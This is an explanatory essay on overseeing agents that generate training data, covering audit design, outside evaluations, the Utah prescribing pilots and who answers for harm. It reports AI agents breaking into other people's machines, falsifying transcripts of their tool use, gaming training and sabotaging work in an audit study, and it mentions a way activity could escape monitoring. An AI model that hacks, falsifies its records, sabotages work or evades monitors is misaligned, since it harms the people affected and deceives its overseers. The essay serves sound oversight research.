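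Training a small model on the data before training the full one tests the whole set at once, so it can reveal problems that people can't find by reading. If the invoice tasks teach distrust of foreign suppliers, the small model may show it. But results from a small model may not hold for the full one. The training methods that Anthropic's agents devised did carry over to larger models, but the small gain from AutoData's choice of pre-training documents did not. A test on an unrelated small model could also miss subliminal learning, which needs closely matched models. The test should therefore use a model as close as possible to the final one. It should also include the other data that the final model will train on, since two batches that are harmless separately can do harm together.

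A protected test set is one that the agent never sees. Ideally, the agent doesn't see its results either. This guards against cheating and against mistaking luck for improvement. Suppose an agent tries 150 equally good datasets, and chance alone moves each test score by about two points (one standard deviation). The best of the 150 will score about five points above the average by luck, and that lead will disappear on fresh questions.

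The protected test becomes less reliable if the agent learns its result after every attempt, because the agent can then keep whatever happens to score well on it too. A company should therefore run the test rarely and tell the agent as little as possible about the outcome. Even if the company guards the questions well, the test can only measure what the people who wrote it thought of.

### Machine review of hundreds of millions of records

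An automated reviewer can look at every item and pass the doubtful ones to people. Anthropic did this on a very large scale in the summer of 2026, when it searched for break-ins by its own models. It was searching transcripts of agents at work rather than training data, but it also had to find a handful of serious cases in a collection too large for people to read.

The first search, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, the company had an agent do the searching. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, including the one of the January 2026 break-in. That transcript was missed because it was left out of the search, not because a human or machine reviewer misjudged it.

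The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training that had nothing to do with hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. People would have needed more than 300,000 hours to review the flagged transcripts at two minutes each, which is a short time for a run that may have lasted a day. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

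Finding all four again is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. At 95 per cent confidence, the result rules out only detection rates below about 47 per cent. The second stage would also have missed any break-in that left none of the signs used in the first.

False alarms are often the hardest part of overseeing a dataset. Suppose an automated reviewer checks the ten million items from the earlier example, catches 89 per cent of the 250 bad ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. It sends people about 222 bad items among 100,000 good ones. Reading those takes more than 3,300 hours, nearly as long as the random sample, although the readers now have a chance to find most of the faults instead of about three. But 449 of every 450 flagged items are fine, and people stop paying attention in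 this sort of work. If the reviewer wrongly flags only one good item in 1,000, the reading time drops to about 340 hours.

A company can test its reviewer by planting faults in the data. If it plants 200 known bad items and the reviewer flags 180, the reviewer catches about 90 per cent of faults of that kind. Planted items also show whether the reviewer is running at all. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's automated safety checks did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback from May 2025 until April 2026. An internal setting had switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. Submitting a forbidden request as a test and checking for the alert would have exposed the failure.

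Reviewers should also be independent of the agent they check. A reviewer model that relies on the agent's explanation may accept it too easily, and one built on the same underlying model as the agent may miss the same errors. People should therefore read some of the items the reviewer passed, as well as those it flagged.

### Stopping the run and withdrawing the data

Detecting a problem is of little use if nobody can act on it. People need a way to stop the agent from outside, by cutting off its computing power and logins, and they need to test it before they have to use it. In the January incident, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort it. The developers had provided a command for this, but apparently nobody had checked that it worked, and it failed because of a mistake in the test set-up. The model tried to give up seven more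 times, and between attempts it broke into other people's machines.

Withdrawing data is harder than stopping the agent. The company needs good logs to know which datasets contain the bad items and which models have trained on them. It could test whether it can trace data with a drill, in which someone picks a batch at random and the team has a day to find every copy and every model that used it. Tracing a batch won't bring back copies that other developers have downloaded, and a model that has already trained on it usually needs retraining from an earlier version.

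| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Common faults that a reader can see in one item | Rare faults, and faults of the whole set |
| Approval of objectives and recipe changes | Unwanted purposes, sources and looser criteria, before they affect any item | Changes with effects that the wording doesn't reveal, and whatever the approver waves through |
| Caps on volume, computing power and sources | Use of excluded sources; otherwise they only limit the damage | Any fault within the limits |
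| Test on a small model | Harm that appears only after training, even from sound items | Effects that need the full model or the full mix of data |
| Protected test set | Apparent gains that come from luck or from fitting the visible tests | Harms that the test doesn't measure |
| Automated reviewers | Rare faults of a known kind, across every item | New kinds of fault, and blind spots shared with the agent |
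| Tested stop and withdrawal | Nothing by itself, but it limits harm once someone notices | Copies and released models that are out of reach |

A company with little money for oversight should probably start by having people approve recipe changes and by keeping a protected test set. Both take few hours of human attention, and neither takes much more as the dataset grows. Automated review is worth adding once somebody knows what to look for.

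### Oversight that loosens with experience

Organisations rarely keep up close supervision for long, and many would like to relax it as an agent builds a good record. Utah is trying this in medicine. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state let an AI system from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by physicians.

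ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it. From then until the 500th patient, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician checks a sample, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system referred to a doctor. To move up a stage, the company must reach 95 per cent agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval. ABC News describes a monthly sample of 10 per cent, whereas ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample and a single physician in the first stage.

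Under the sampling formula, a record of 100 patients without a serious adverse event rules out a rate above 3 per cent, and a record of 500 rules out a rate above 0.6 per cent. That would be a poor guarantee for heart surgery, but it is more acceptable for creams that adults put on mild or moderate acne, particularly because a patient with a bad reaction can message a doctor, whereas a faulty training example produces no such warning.

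Nobody knows yet whether the thresholds are right. In Utah's other prescribing pilot, a system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, and physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce acknowledges in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about that pilot. Bressman (2026) calls the approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*. As of June 2026, the pilot was still in its first phase, and the state considered it too early for firm conclusions.

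Staged review would transfer poorly to an agent that changes its own recipe, even if it works well in Utah. A record of good cases is evidence about future cases only if the same process produces both. Nolla's system can choose only from treatments approved in advance. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow the methods and safety protocols in its proposal, and any amendment needs written approval signed by all parties. The 501st prescription therefore comes from much the same system as the first 500.

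If an agent goes through 126 versions of its instructions, as Autodata's did, and people review 500 items spread evenly over those versions, they see about four from each. Finding no faults in four items rules out only a fault rate above 53 per cent. Pooling all 500 would hide how little the review shows about the current version, because most of the items came from versions that the agent no longer uses.

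The early record is also likely to make later versions of the agent look more trustworthy than they are. An agent that keeps the changes that raise its score will, over time, find whatever weaknesses the scoring has, so the risk of gaming grows during the run. Staged review is based on the opposite assumption, that the risk is greatest at the start.

A company could deal with this by keeping a separate record for each version of the recipe, instead of one record for the agent. A new source or a looser acceptance criterion would reset the count to zero, while a change of wording might need only a few dozen new checks. The record should also count only for the kind of decision that people reviewed. A record of 500 good invoice tasks justifies lighter checks on invoice tasks, but it doesn't justify letting the agent choose its own sources.

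### Whether to build fully autonomous agents at all

Some researchers think that an agent should never reach the point where people give up control completely. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make the best-known case for this. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into the following year. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

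1. Autonomy comes in degrees, and each step up takes some control from people. At the lowest of five levels, a model's output has no effect on what a program does next. At the higher levels the model chooses between paths, then chooses tools, then decides whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.
2. The language models behind agents make mistakes and behave inconsistently, and these faults compound over many steps.
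3. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can block communication with outsiders, for example. An agent that writes and runs its own code can cause breaches that they did not foresee, and may get round their safeguards.
4. The possible harms include loss of life, and a failure of safety often leads to others, such as leaks of private information.
5. Semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit, and full autonomy adds no clear benefit of its own.

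They conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. In support, they cite a false alarm, which they date to 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

The conclusion depends on how full autonomy is defined. The paper's text defines it as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", while its table of levels mentions only writing and running new code. A large share of today's data-generating agents already meet the table's definition, since they routinely write scripts in a closed environment. Most don't meet the definition in the text, which makes the conclusion narrower and much easier to accept, because it then applies only to an agent that can change its own limits, such as one that rewrites its acceptance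 criterion and opens new sources without asking anyone.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Mitchell and colleagues list assistance, efficiency and relevance among the benefits that can grow with autonomy. They based their review on products and research available by early 2025. Developers who let agents run for days clearly believe they gain something by it. To show that the last step isn't worth taking, the paper would have to weigh the added benefit against the added risk, but it mostly shows that the risk goes up. The missile story also involves more than human presence, because the officers had a second, independent source of information. The testers in Anthropic's study were present and had the dangerous command in front of them, yet 86 per cent approved it.

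Supporters of graded autonomy accept most of these premises but reject the single line at the top. If autonomy is a design choice, as Feng and colleagues argue, developers could let a data-generating agent pick topics freely and propose changes to its criterion, but never let it change the list of sources. The main objection is that levels of autonomy tend to rise. Feng and colleagues observe that research on agents still concentrates on automating tasks, probably because benchmarks measure how accurately an agent finishes a task alone. Users also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps, although they interrupted more often when something looked wrong. That may be a sensible way to supervise, but it lets users' comfort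 set the level, and people can get comfortable with an agent that hasn't become any safer. Utah requires measured results and a signature before a company can move up a level, which guards against this better than habit does.

A third position is that people need only judge the results. If the data is good and the trained model behaves well, it hardly matters how the agent got there, so watching the process wastes time. Few researchers defend this view without qualification, but Agarwal, Amini and colleagues at IBM Research come fairly close in *Can AI Autonomously Build, Operate, and Use the Entire Data Stack?* (2025). They propose agents that run a company's entire data operation, from setting up databases to producing forecasts. People would clarify the goals, approve actions that change the state of a system, and receive the results. They hope this will reduce weeks of work to hours.

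But even this design includes an approval step partway through, and Agarwal and colleagues concede that changes with knock-on effects often require human oversight and careful validation. Reviewing outcomes works when a bad result, such as a slow database, is easy to recognise and undo. If a dataset teaches a model a habit nobody has thought to test for, the problem is hard to recognise and undo, at least once the model is in use. Some harm also occurs before there is any result to review. The Medicare agent, for example, broke into the portal before it had statistics to show its operators.

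## What must be recorded, and who should audit it?

Finished data rarely shows whether an agent kept to its purpose, its sources and its acceptance criterion, so people need a record of the work to check this afterwards. Many of those people, such as a new engineer, an outside auditor or a court, will not know the project. The record should let them work out who authorised the objective, which model and recipe made each batch, which sources the agent used, what it rejected and why, when the acceptance criterion changed, and which models trained on the result.

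### The record of one batch

The company with the invoice tasks might keep the following record for one hour of its agent's work. The names and numbers are fictional.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Batch | INV-0412, 14 March, 09:00 to 10:00 |
| Purpose | Teach the invoice model to check whether a newer document replaces an older one |
| Authorised by | Head of data, 2 March; valid until 31 March |
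| Models | Exact versions of the agent's model, the verifier and the target model |
| Recipe | Version 37, with full prompts and settings; one line differs from version 36 |
| Sources | 1,200 invented supplier profiles; a public company register, copied 1 March under an open licence; no customer files |
| Acceptance criterion | Version 5: a checked answer exists, and the target model solves the task in one to four of six attempts |
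| Changes to the criterion | None since 6 March. At 08:40 on 14 March the agent asked to drop the checked answer; the duty engineer refused |
| Drafts | 31,400 written, 5,000 accepted |
| Reasons for rejection | 17,900 too easy; 5,300 never solved; 2,100 without a checked answer; 1,100 near-copies |
| Human review | One reviewer read 60 accepted and 40 rejected tasks and found two faults |
| Content hashes | One for the accepted tasks, one for the rejected tasks |
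| Models trained on it | Trial model, 16 March; invoice model 2.4, 2 April |

The rejected drafts help an auditor see how the criterion works in practice. In this hour the agent accepted 16 per cent of its drafts. If it accepted 60 per cent in the next hour under the same written criterion, the verifier may have stopped working, or the agent may have found a way round it. The refused request is also worth keeping, because if an agent asks for the same exception every day, somebody will probably grant it eventually.

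The company can't complete the last row when the agent makes the batch, because it has to add an entry whenever a model trains on the data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case over pirated books. The parties settled for $1.5 billion, and the terms required Anthropic to destroy the pirated datasets and certify that no deployed model had trained on them. Such entries would matter a great deal in a case like this, because a company can only certify that if it knows what each of its models trained on.

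Researchers also need such records, as the uncertainty over Autodata's thresholds shows. Kang and colleagues stored the full trajectories of their agents in CURATION-BENCH.

An older kind of record is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). Every dataset would come with a document, like the one that accompanies an electronic component, explaining why people made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. Datasheets made dataset creators write down what they had previously kept in their heads, and Darapaneni and colleagues still want one for every training dataset.

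A datasheet describes a finished dataset that people made in one way. An agent like Autodata's may change its instructions more than a hundred times in one search, so "How was the data collected?" could have just as many answers. A datasheet also has no natural place to record refused requests or when a criterion changed. It can still serve as a summary for people who want to reuse the data, preferably compiled by software from the batch records.

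### Lineage and tamper-evident logs

Lineage connects these records. Darapaneni and colleagues, among others, use the word only for what happened to the data, and call its origin and the rights attached to it "provenance". An auditor needs both. OpenLineage, an open standard for such records, describes each step as a job, a run of that job, and the datasets that went in and came out. For the invoice company, recipe version 37 is the job, its execution from nine to ten is the run, the supplier profiles are the input, and the batch is the output. Engineers can follow these links backwards from a faulty model to the recipe that caused the fault, or forwards from a patient's forum post to every model trained on it.

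The links are only useful if people can tell whether a file has changed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called its content hash. The common function SHA-256 produces a 64-character code, and changing one digit on one invoice gives a completely different code. If the training system logs the hash of every file it loads, an auditor can check whether an archived file is the one the model trained on.

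Hashes can protect the log too. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry, *H* is the hash function and ∥ means joining two texts together, the log gives each entry the code

$$
h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel e_i)
$$

Each code depends on every earlier entry, so if somebody edits entry 500, every code from there on stops matching. A person who controls the log could recompute them all, so the company can send the latest code to its auditor every day. A rewritten log then won't match the auditor's copy. Such a log is called tamper-evident because it reveals changes, though it can't prevent them. A related method, the hash tree, combines the hashes of all the items in pairs until only one remains. It lets the company prove that an item belongs to a dataset of ten million by showing about 24 hashes, without revealing any other item.

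However, protecting a log does not make a false entry true. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) summarises what METR and the safety research group Redwood Research found when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. About 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, because working environments had reset or runs had ended early. The agents had also learned to falsify the record of their tool use, so in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators reviewed, the commands and outputs did not match what the agents had done.

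The software that writes the log should be outside the agent's control, for example in the gateway through which the agent reaches files and websites. It should number the entries so that gaps are visible, and the company should compare the log with an independent record, such as its computing bills. Agarwal and colleagues propose that agents generate the audit logs as part of running a company's data operation. This would save work, but if an agent dropped a rule, the only record of the change would be the one the agent wrote.

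### Keeping records without keeping people's data

Auditors would like a company to keep its records for as long as anybody uses a model trained on the data, which could be many years. But the GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The two aims conflict badly for patient stories, though hardly at all for invented invoices. A complete log for patient stories would contain the original posts and every draft based on them, including those the agent rejected, so it could easily hold more health data than the dataset itself. Lawsuits are another reason to keep records, since courts have treated logs of model outputs as evidence and, according to Darapaneni and colleagues, will look closely at how companies delete them.

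A tamper-evident log makes deletion harder, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The company can still delete a patient's post without breaking the chain if it stores the texts elsewhere and puts only their hashes in the log. But an ordinary hash of a short text isn't anonymous. There are only a billion possible nine-digit patient numbers, and a computer can hash all of them in minutes to see which one matches. Adding a long random key to the text before hashing it prevents this, provided the company keeps the key secret and deletes it along with the text.

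A reasonable compromise is for the company to check that the purpose, the recipe, the changes to the criterion and the counts contain no personal data, then keep them for as long as any model trained on the batch is in use. It would delete texts based on real people much sooner, unless an investigation needed them. An auditor who suspected a fault two years later could then see how the agent made the data but could not read the deleted texts. Running the recipe again would produce similar but not identical items, so some faults would be impossible to trace. The company should weigh this loss before it lets an agent use personal data.

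### Training-run assessments

Staff who don't run the agent can check most of these records, but they have a harder time convincing people outside the company. Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished models. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that they also examine a model's post-training (all training after pre-training), including its intermediate versions, its data and the developer's response to warning signs.

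Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers don't want. The final version of a scheming model escapes detection only if it behaves well whenever people could catch it and its reasoning is too obscure for them to interpret. An earlier version might have been clumsier or easier to interpret. Apollo is very uncertain how often this would happen, but argues that it is likely enough to justify checking earlier versions.

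Some evidence suggests that finished models can mislead their testers. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed remarks about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite work in which o3 mentioned being tested 2 per cent of the time early in one stretch of reinforcement learning and more than 20 per cent of the time later.

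Apollo divides the assessments into three tiers.

| Tier | Access needed | What it can show | Risk to trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of intermediate versions | Saved versions of the model, or test results from them, with the raw reasoning | Whether a tendency such as power-seeking appeared during training and later disappeared from view | Moderate: a rival could learn from the reasoning, but only with a great deal of it |
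| Data inspection | Examples the model imitated; training environments and reward models; the model's scored attempts | Whether training rewarded the behaviour, and whether one faulty dataset or many environments caused it | Highest: bulk data, plus details of the training method |
| Process review | A log of what the developer saw, decided and changed, possibly redacted | Whether repeated fixes removed a problem or only the signs of it | Lower than data inspection |

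In the simplest version of the first tier, the assessor sends the developer a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on intermediate versions of its model and returns the transcripts. Apollo thinks developers could start doing this immediately. Letting the assessor question the intermediate versions directly is more informative, because the assessor can then follow up an odd answer with a new test.

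However, such tests can't establish how the model behaved in training. Gaming a test is a warning sign, but if the model gamed its training tasks, training may have rewarded it for doing so thousands of times. Inspecting the training data can show whether this happened. Developers screen their own data, but Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic has not measured how well its screening of training environments works, and that some problematic environments got through.

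Process review covers what happens after someone notices a problem. If a model starts to exploit a faulty grader, for example, the developer can repair the grader and resume from a version of the model saved before the trouble began, or add examples of good behaviour and continue training. Either may be sensible once. But if the developer responds to every alarming passage of reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning, the model's reasoning will eventually look fine but give monitors little information. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of such training is too much.

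Apollo is referring to developers' decisions, but a data-generating agent may make similar decisions dozens of times a day, so a process review would have to cover those too. Batch records like the one above would already provide most of the log.

### Ways to limit what the assessor sees

Some secrets, such as training data, are valuable only in bulk, while others, such as a detail of the algorithm, fit in a sentence. To protect the first kind, the assessor can work on the developer's computers, with a limit on how much data leaves them. At ten megabytes a day, copying a 100-gigabyte dataset would take about 27 years. An assessor can't be made to forget a secret of the second kind, so Apollo can offer only confidentiality agreements for those.

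Apollo also suggests three ways to start data inspections with less exposure. One is for the developer to find two versions of the model from nearby points in training that behave very differently, and share only the data used between them. This suits a fault that appears suddenly. It would probably miss a habit that built up slowly over hundreds of environments. It would probably also miss the kind of combined harm that Clarke and colleagues found, if one of the batches was not in the shared data.

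Another option is for the assessor to practise on an old run, whose secrets have lost much of their value. The assessor learns the method but finds out little about the model the developer is about to release.

In the most restrictive arrangement, the assessor never sees the data directly. The assessor writes instructions for a grading model, such as to look for signs that the model being trained is gaming its training, and the developer runs the grader on the whole dataset and reports the scores. Apollo expects that the assessor would need to see some raw data to improve the instructions, perhaps only the examples that score highest or that different graders disagree on most. The assessor also has to trust the developer to grade the right dataset. A hash tree could help verify this. If the developer gave the assessor the final hash at the time of training, the assessor could later request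 a few random items and check that they belonged to that dataset.

Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers accepting the idea, but it doesn't oversell the benefits to them. It doubts that outsiders would find many faults that developers already have reasons to look for, and thinks outsiders are needed mainly to find the faults that developers lack reasons to look for. It expects the assessments to cause little delay, since assessors can work while training continues.

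### Anthropic's test of its own audit

Access is of little use if auditors can't recognise a bad model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this at Anthropic. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew the company's internal systems. To make the training data, they told a model to sabotage Anthropic's work and let it plan in a scratchpad. The instructions called for subtle sabotage for two of the saboteurs and as much damage as possible for the third. The researchers then deleted the instructions and the scratchpad and trained on what was left. They also included two benign models for comparison.

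Petri, the automated audit, tested all five models with about 700 starting instructions, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, a co-author who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, without being told, and got all five right. He put the chance that each saboteur was working against the company above 97 per cent, and the chance for each benign model below 50 per cent. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, but he also found explicit sabotage by all three saboteurs, which is much stronger evidence than the score.

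On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three sabotaging models, the most destructive. It had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two, but it left this out of its overall reports, and the two models' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. The benign models also misbehaved in scattered ways, which may have hidden the difference. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for bad behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if it had compared the models with the released Sonnet 4.5, which behaved better than any of the five. Even so, people who audit data would do well to read the worst-scoring items instead of relying on an average.

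The test provides very little evidence about subtle faults. Although two of the saboteurs had learned from examples of subtle sabotage, all three sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain, and none had learned to hide from an audit. Suppose a model lowered its success rate on coding tasks from 80 to 75 per cent by making ordinary mistakes. No single transcript would prove sabotage. An auditor would need about 1,100 tasks from that model and as many from an honest one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. In practice, there may be no honest version to compare it with. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated auditors investigate such patterns effectively.

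The saboteurs' training data also shows why a batch record should include the full prompts. In one example, somebody asks whether an account needs an administrator role, and the model suggests a more restrictive role that would not have allowed the work. A reviewer would probably take this for cautious security advice, but anybody who read the prompts used to generate the data would find the instruction to sabotage. This check works only when the prompts reveal the fault, and an agent that was hiding its purpose would be unlikely to write it into them.

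### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

At the start of the year, Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely if ever received training data, and that developers decided what they did receive. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out three levels of access, from asking the model questions to inspecting its internal workings and documentation. It puts the methods for generating and checking synthetic data in the most comprehensive level of disclosure. Outside evaluators also had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the EU's code of practice for such models suggests at least 20 business days.

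Access has since improved, mainly through embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its staff's. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the narrow terms of the OpenAI investigation. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, ahead of a White House deadline for hiring outside auditors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access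 Sam Altman had promised.

| Assessment | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person for three weeks, testing part of the monitoring of internal agents | A pilot with a narrow scope |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | Three people for six days, with about 1,300 transcripts of the break-in | Seven agreed questions; no queries to the main model involved; OpenAI could redact anything not public |
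| METR at Anthropic, October | Internal evidence on how much AI speeds up the company's research | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, though METR could disclose this |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November | A first phase of embedded assessments | Less than employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz |

Even with limited access, METR found in March that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity look as if it came from somewhere else and so escape monitoring. METR called such flaws "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's systems. But that assessment covered monitoring and the OpenAI one covered a break-in, so neither included an inspection of training data.

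The evidence that access to data matters comes from an experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. A team with the model's parameters and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not.

### Objections to outside audits

An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the developer. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest remedies from other industries. Auditors would disclose their ties to the developer, rotate between assignments and wait before taking a job with a company they had assessed. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year. Auditors would also control the text of their reports, and their pay would never depend on the result. Anthropic adds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company. These rules help, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can decide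 not to rehire it. As long as audits are voluntary, readers of the report should at least be able to see who paid, what the auditor asked for and didn't get, and whether redactions affect the conclusions.

Auditors also lack agreed criteria. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field in which auditors were short of shared standards, tools and legal protection. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report supported by Google, found no widely accepted framework for what access each kind of evaluation needs. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has to say whether a model is safe, but it matters less for an audit of data records, which can begin with the company's own rules. An auditor doesn't need a theory of what makes good data to determine whether every invoice task had a checked answer.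 A company with lax rules could pass such an audit, so the auditor should publish the rules along with the verdict.

Audits are expensive, and few people are qualified to do them. The OpenAI investigation was planned for two days on site but took six, and its AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. More computing power can sometimes make up for limited access. Goyal and colleagues trained small models to act as auditors and varied their access, data and computing power. When the auditors measured whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more data and computing power helped more than access to the model's internal workings, but that access was decisive for detecting a developer who reported false answers. Most of these experiments used small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to large models. Still, the results suggest that scarce experts should concentrate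 on cases where the developer might be hiding something and leave routine counts to software.

Developers worry most about leaks. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk, from theft of the model to access that continues after the evaluation ends. Having auditors work on the company's premises and computers reduces several of these risks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues add that an auditor who must wait before joining a competitor may be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join one immediately. The objection to audits is strongest for data inspection, since a good recipe for synthetic data can be short and valuable. An auditor who needs to read the recipe may have to accept tighter restrictions on future work than one who only tests intermediate versions of the model.

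Auditors will use AI, which may have the same blind spots as the model that made the data. METR and Redwood Research had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. When Anthropic tested its monitoring of reinforcement learning on known ways of cheating, the monitoring reliably caught about 90 per cent of them. It missed one in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. Auditors can test their own tools in a similar way, by planting known faults in the data. They can also use models from different developers and have people read the items on which the models disagree. Those models may still have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who have never met.

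## Who is answerable for data whose objective an agent chose?

An audit may show that an agent dropped a rule, but it does not settle who is answerable if the data later harms someone. Some researchers doubt that anyone could fairly be held answerable.

That doubt is older than data-generating agents. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Manufacturers had traditionally answered for defects in their products, but Matthias argued that they cannot control a machine that keeps learning. Society would have to ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do. Momha raises a similar concern about synthetic data in *The Synthetic Mirror*. Together, the two lines of thought lead to this argument:

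1. Many parties make, alter and use the data, and each controls only part of the process.
2. No person chose what the data was for, because an agent did.
3. If a model trained on the data causes harm, nobody can trace the harm to a particular decision.
4. It is unfair to hold people responsible for harm unless they chose its cause or somebody can show how they contributed.
5. It is therefore unfair to hold anybody responsible.

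Momha's own argument rests on the number of parties involved and on missing records. Developers often fail to document who created a synthetic dataset, which sources and models they used, and how they filtered the result. Momha warns that synthetic data could then become a form of "data laundering", in which nobody can link a bad result to any input or decision. Momha asks lawmakers to amend existing laws and does not conclude that accountability is impossible. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that it is impossible under certain formal conditions, but the proof does not show how many companies meet those conditions.

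### Whether many hands leave nobody responsible

Responsibility for a shared decision depends more on how people share it than on how many of them there are. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) bases responsibility on whether someone could have prevented the outcome. Suppose two reviewers both approve a faulty dataset. If the company requires two objections to block a dataset, neither reviewer could have stopped it alone, so by this test neither is responsible. The company can close this gap by letting one objection block a dataset, because either reviewer could then have stopped it and both would be responsible.

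*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a stricter result by Braham and van Hees about groups that judge options by several criteria. If a procedure leaves no gap in responsibility and does not fragment it, a single member must be making the decision. This is an argument for giving one named person the final say over a data project's purpose, sources and acceptance criterion, although that person may well be overworked or wrong.

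The EU already expects something similar of the largest developers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies following the code must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code would probably not cover an error in one company's medical app, but it shows that an organisation can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong.

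### A discovery that two teams claim

In all the systems described earlier, people chose the purpose of the data and decided how much to leave to the agent, so it is usually an exaggeration to say that no person chose the objective. But it can be hard to establish afterwards how much they steered the work, as a dispute in biology illustrates.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system combines a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with a series of DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that led to a gene-editing tool. Anthropic did not know what the system does.

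Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says the discovery was made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, says that the researchers chose reverse transcriptases as the family to search and that the agents surveyed them across 1.9 billion protein clusters. According to the report, the session transcripts show that Claude noticed the odd repeats by reading the DNA directly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the report as saying that the search ran "without human intervention" but that in the later phase "the authors directed the analysis". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude "mostly, though not entirely" found the system.

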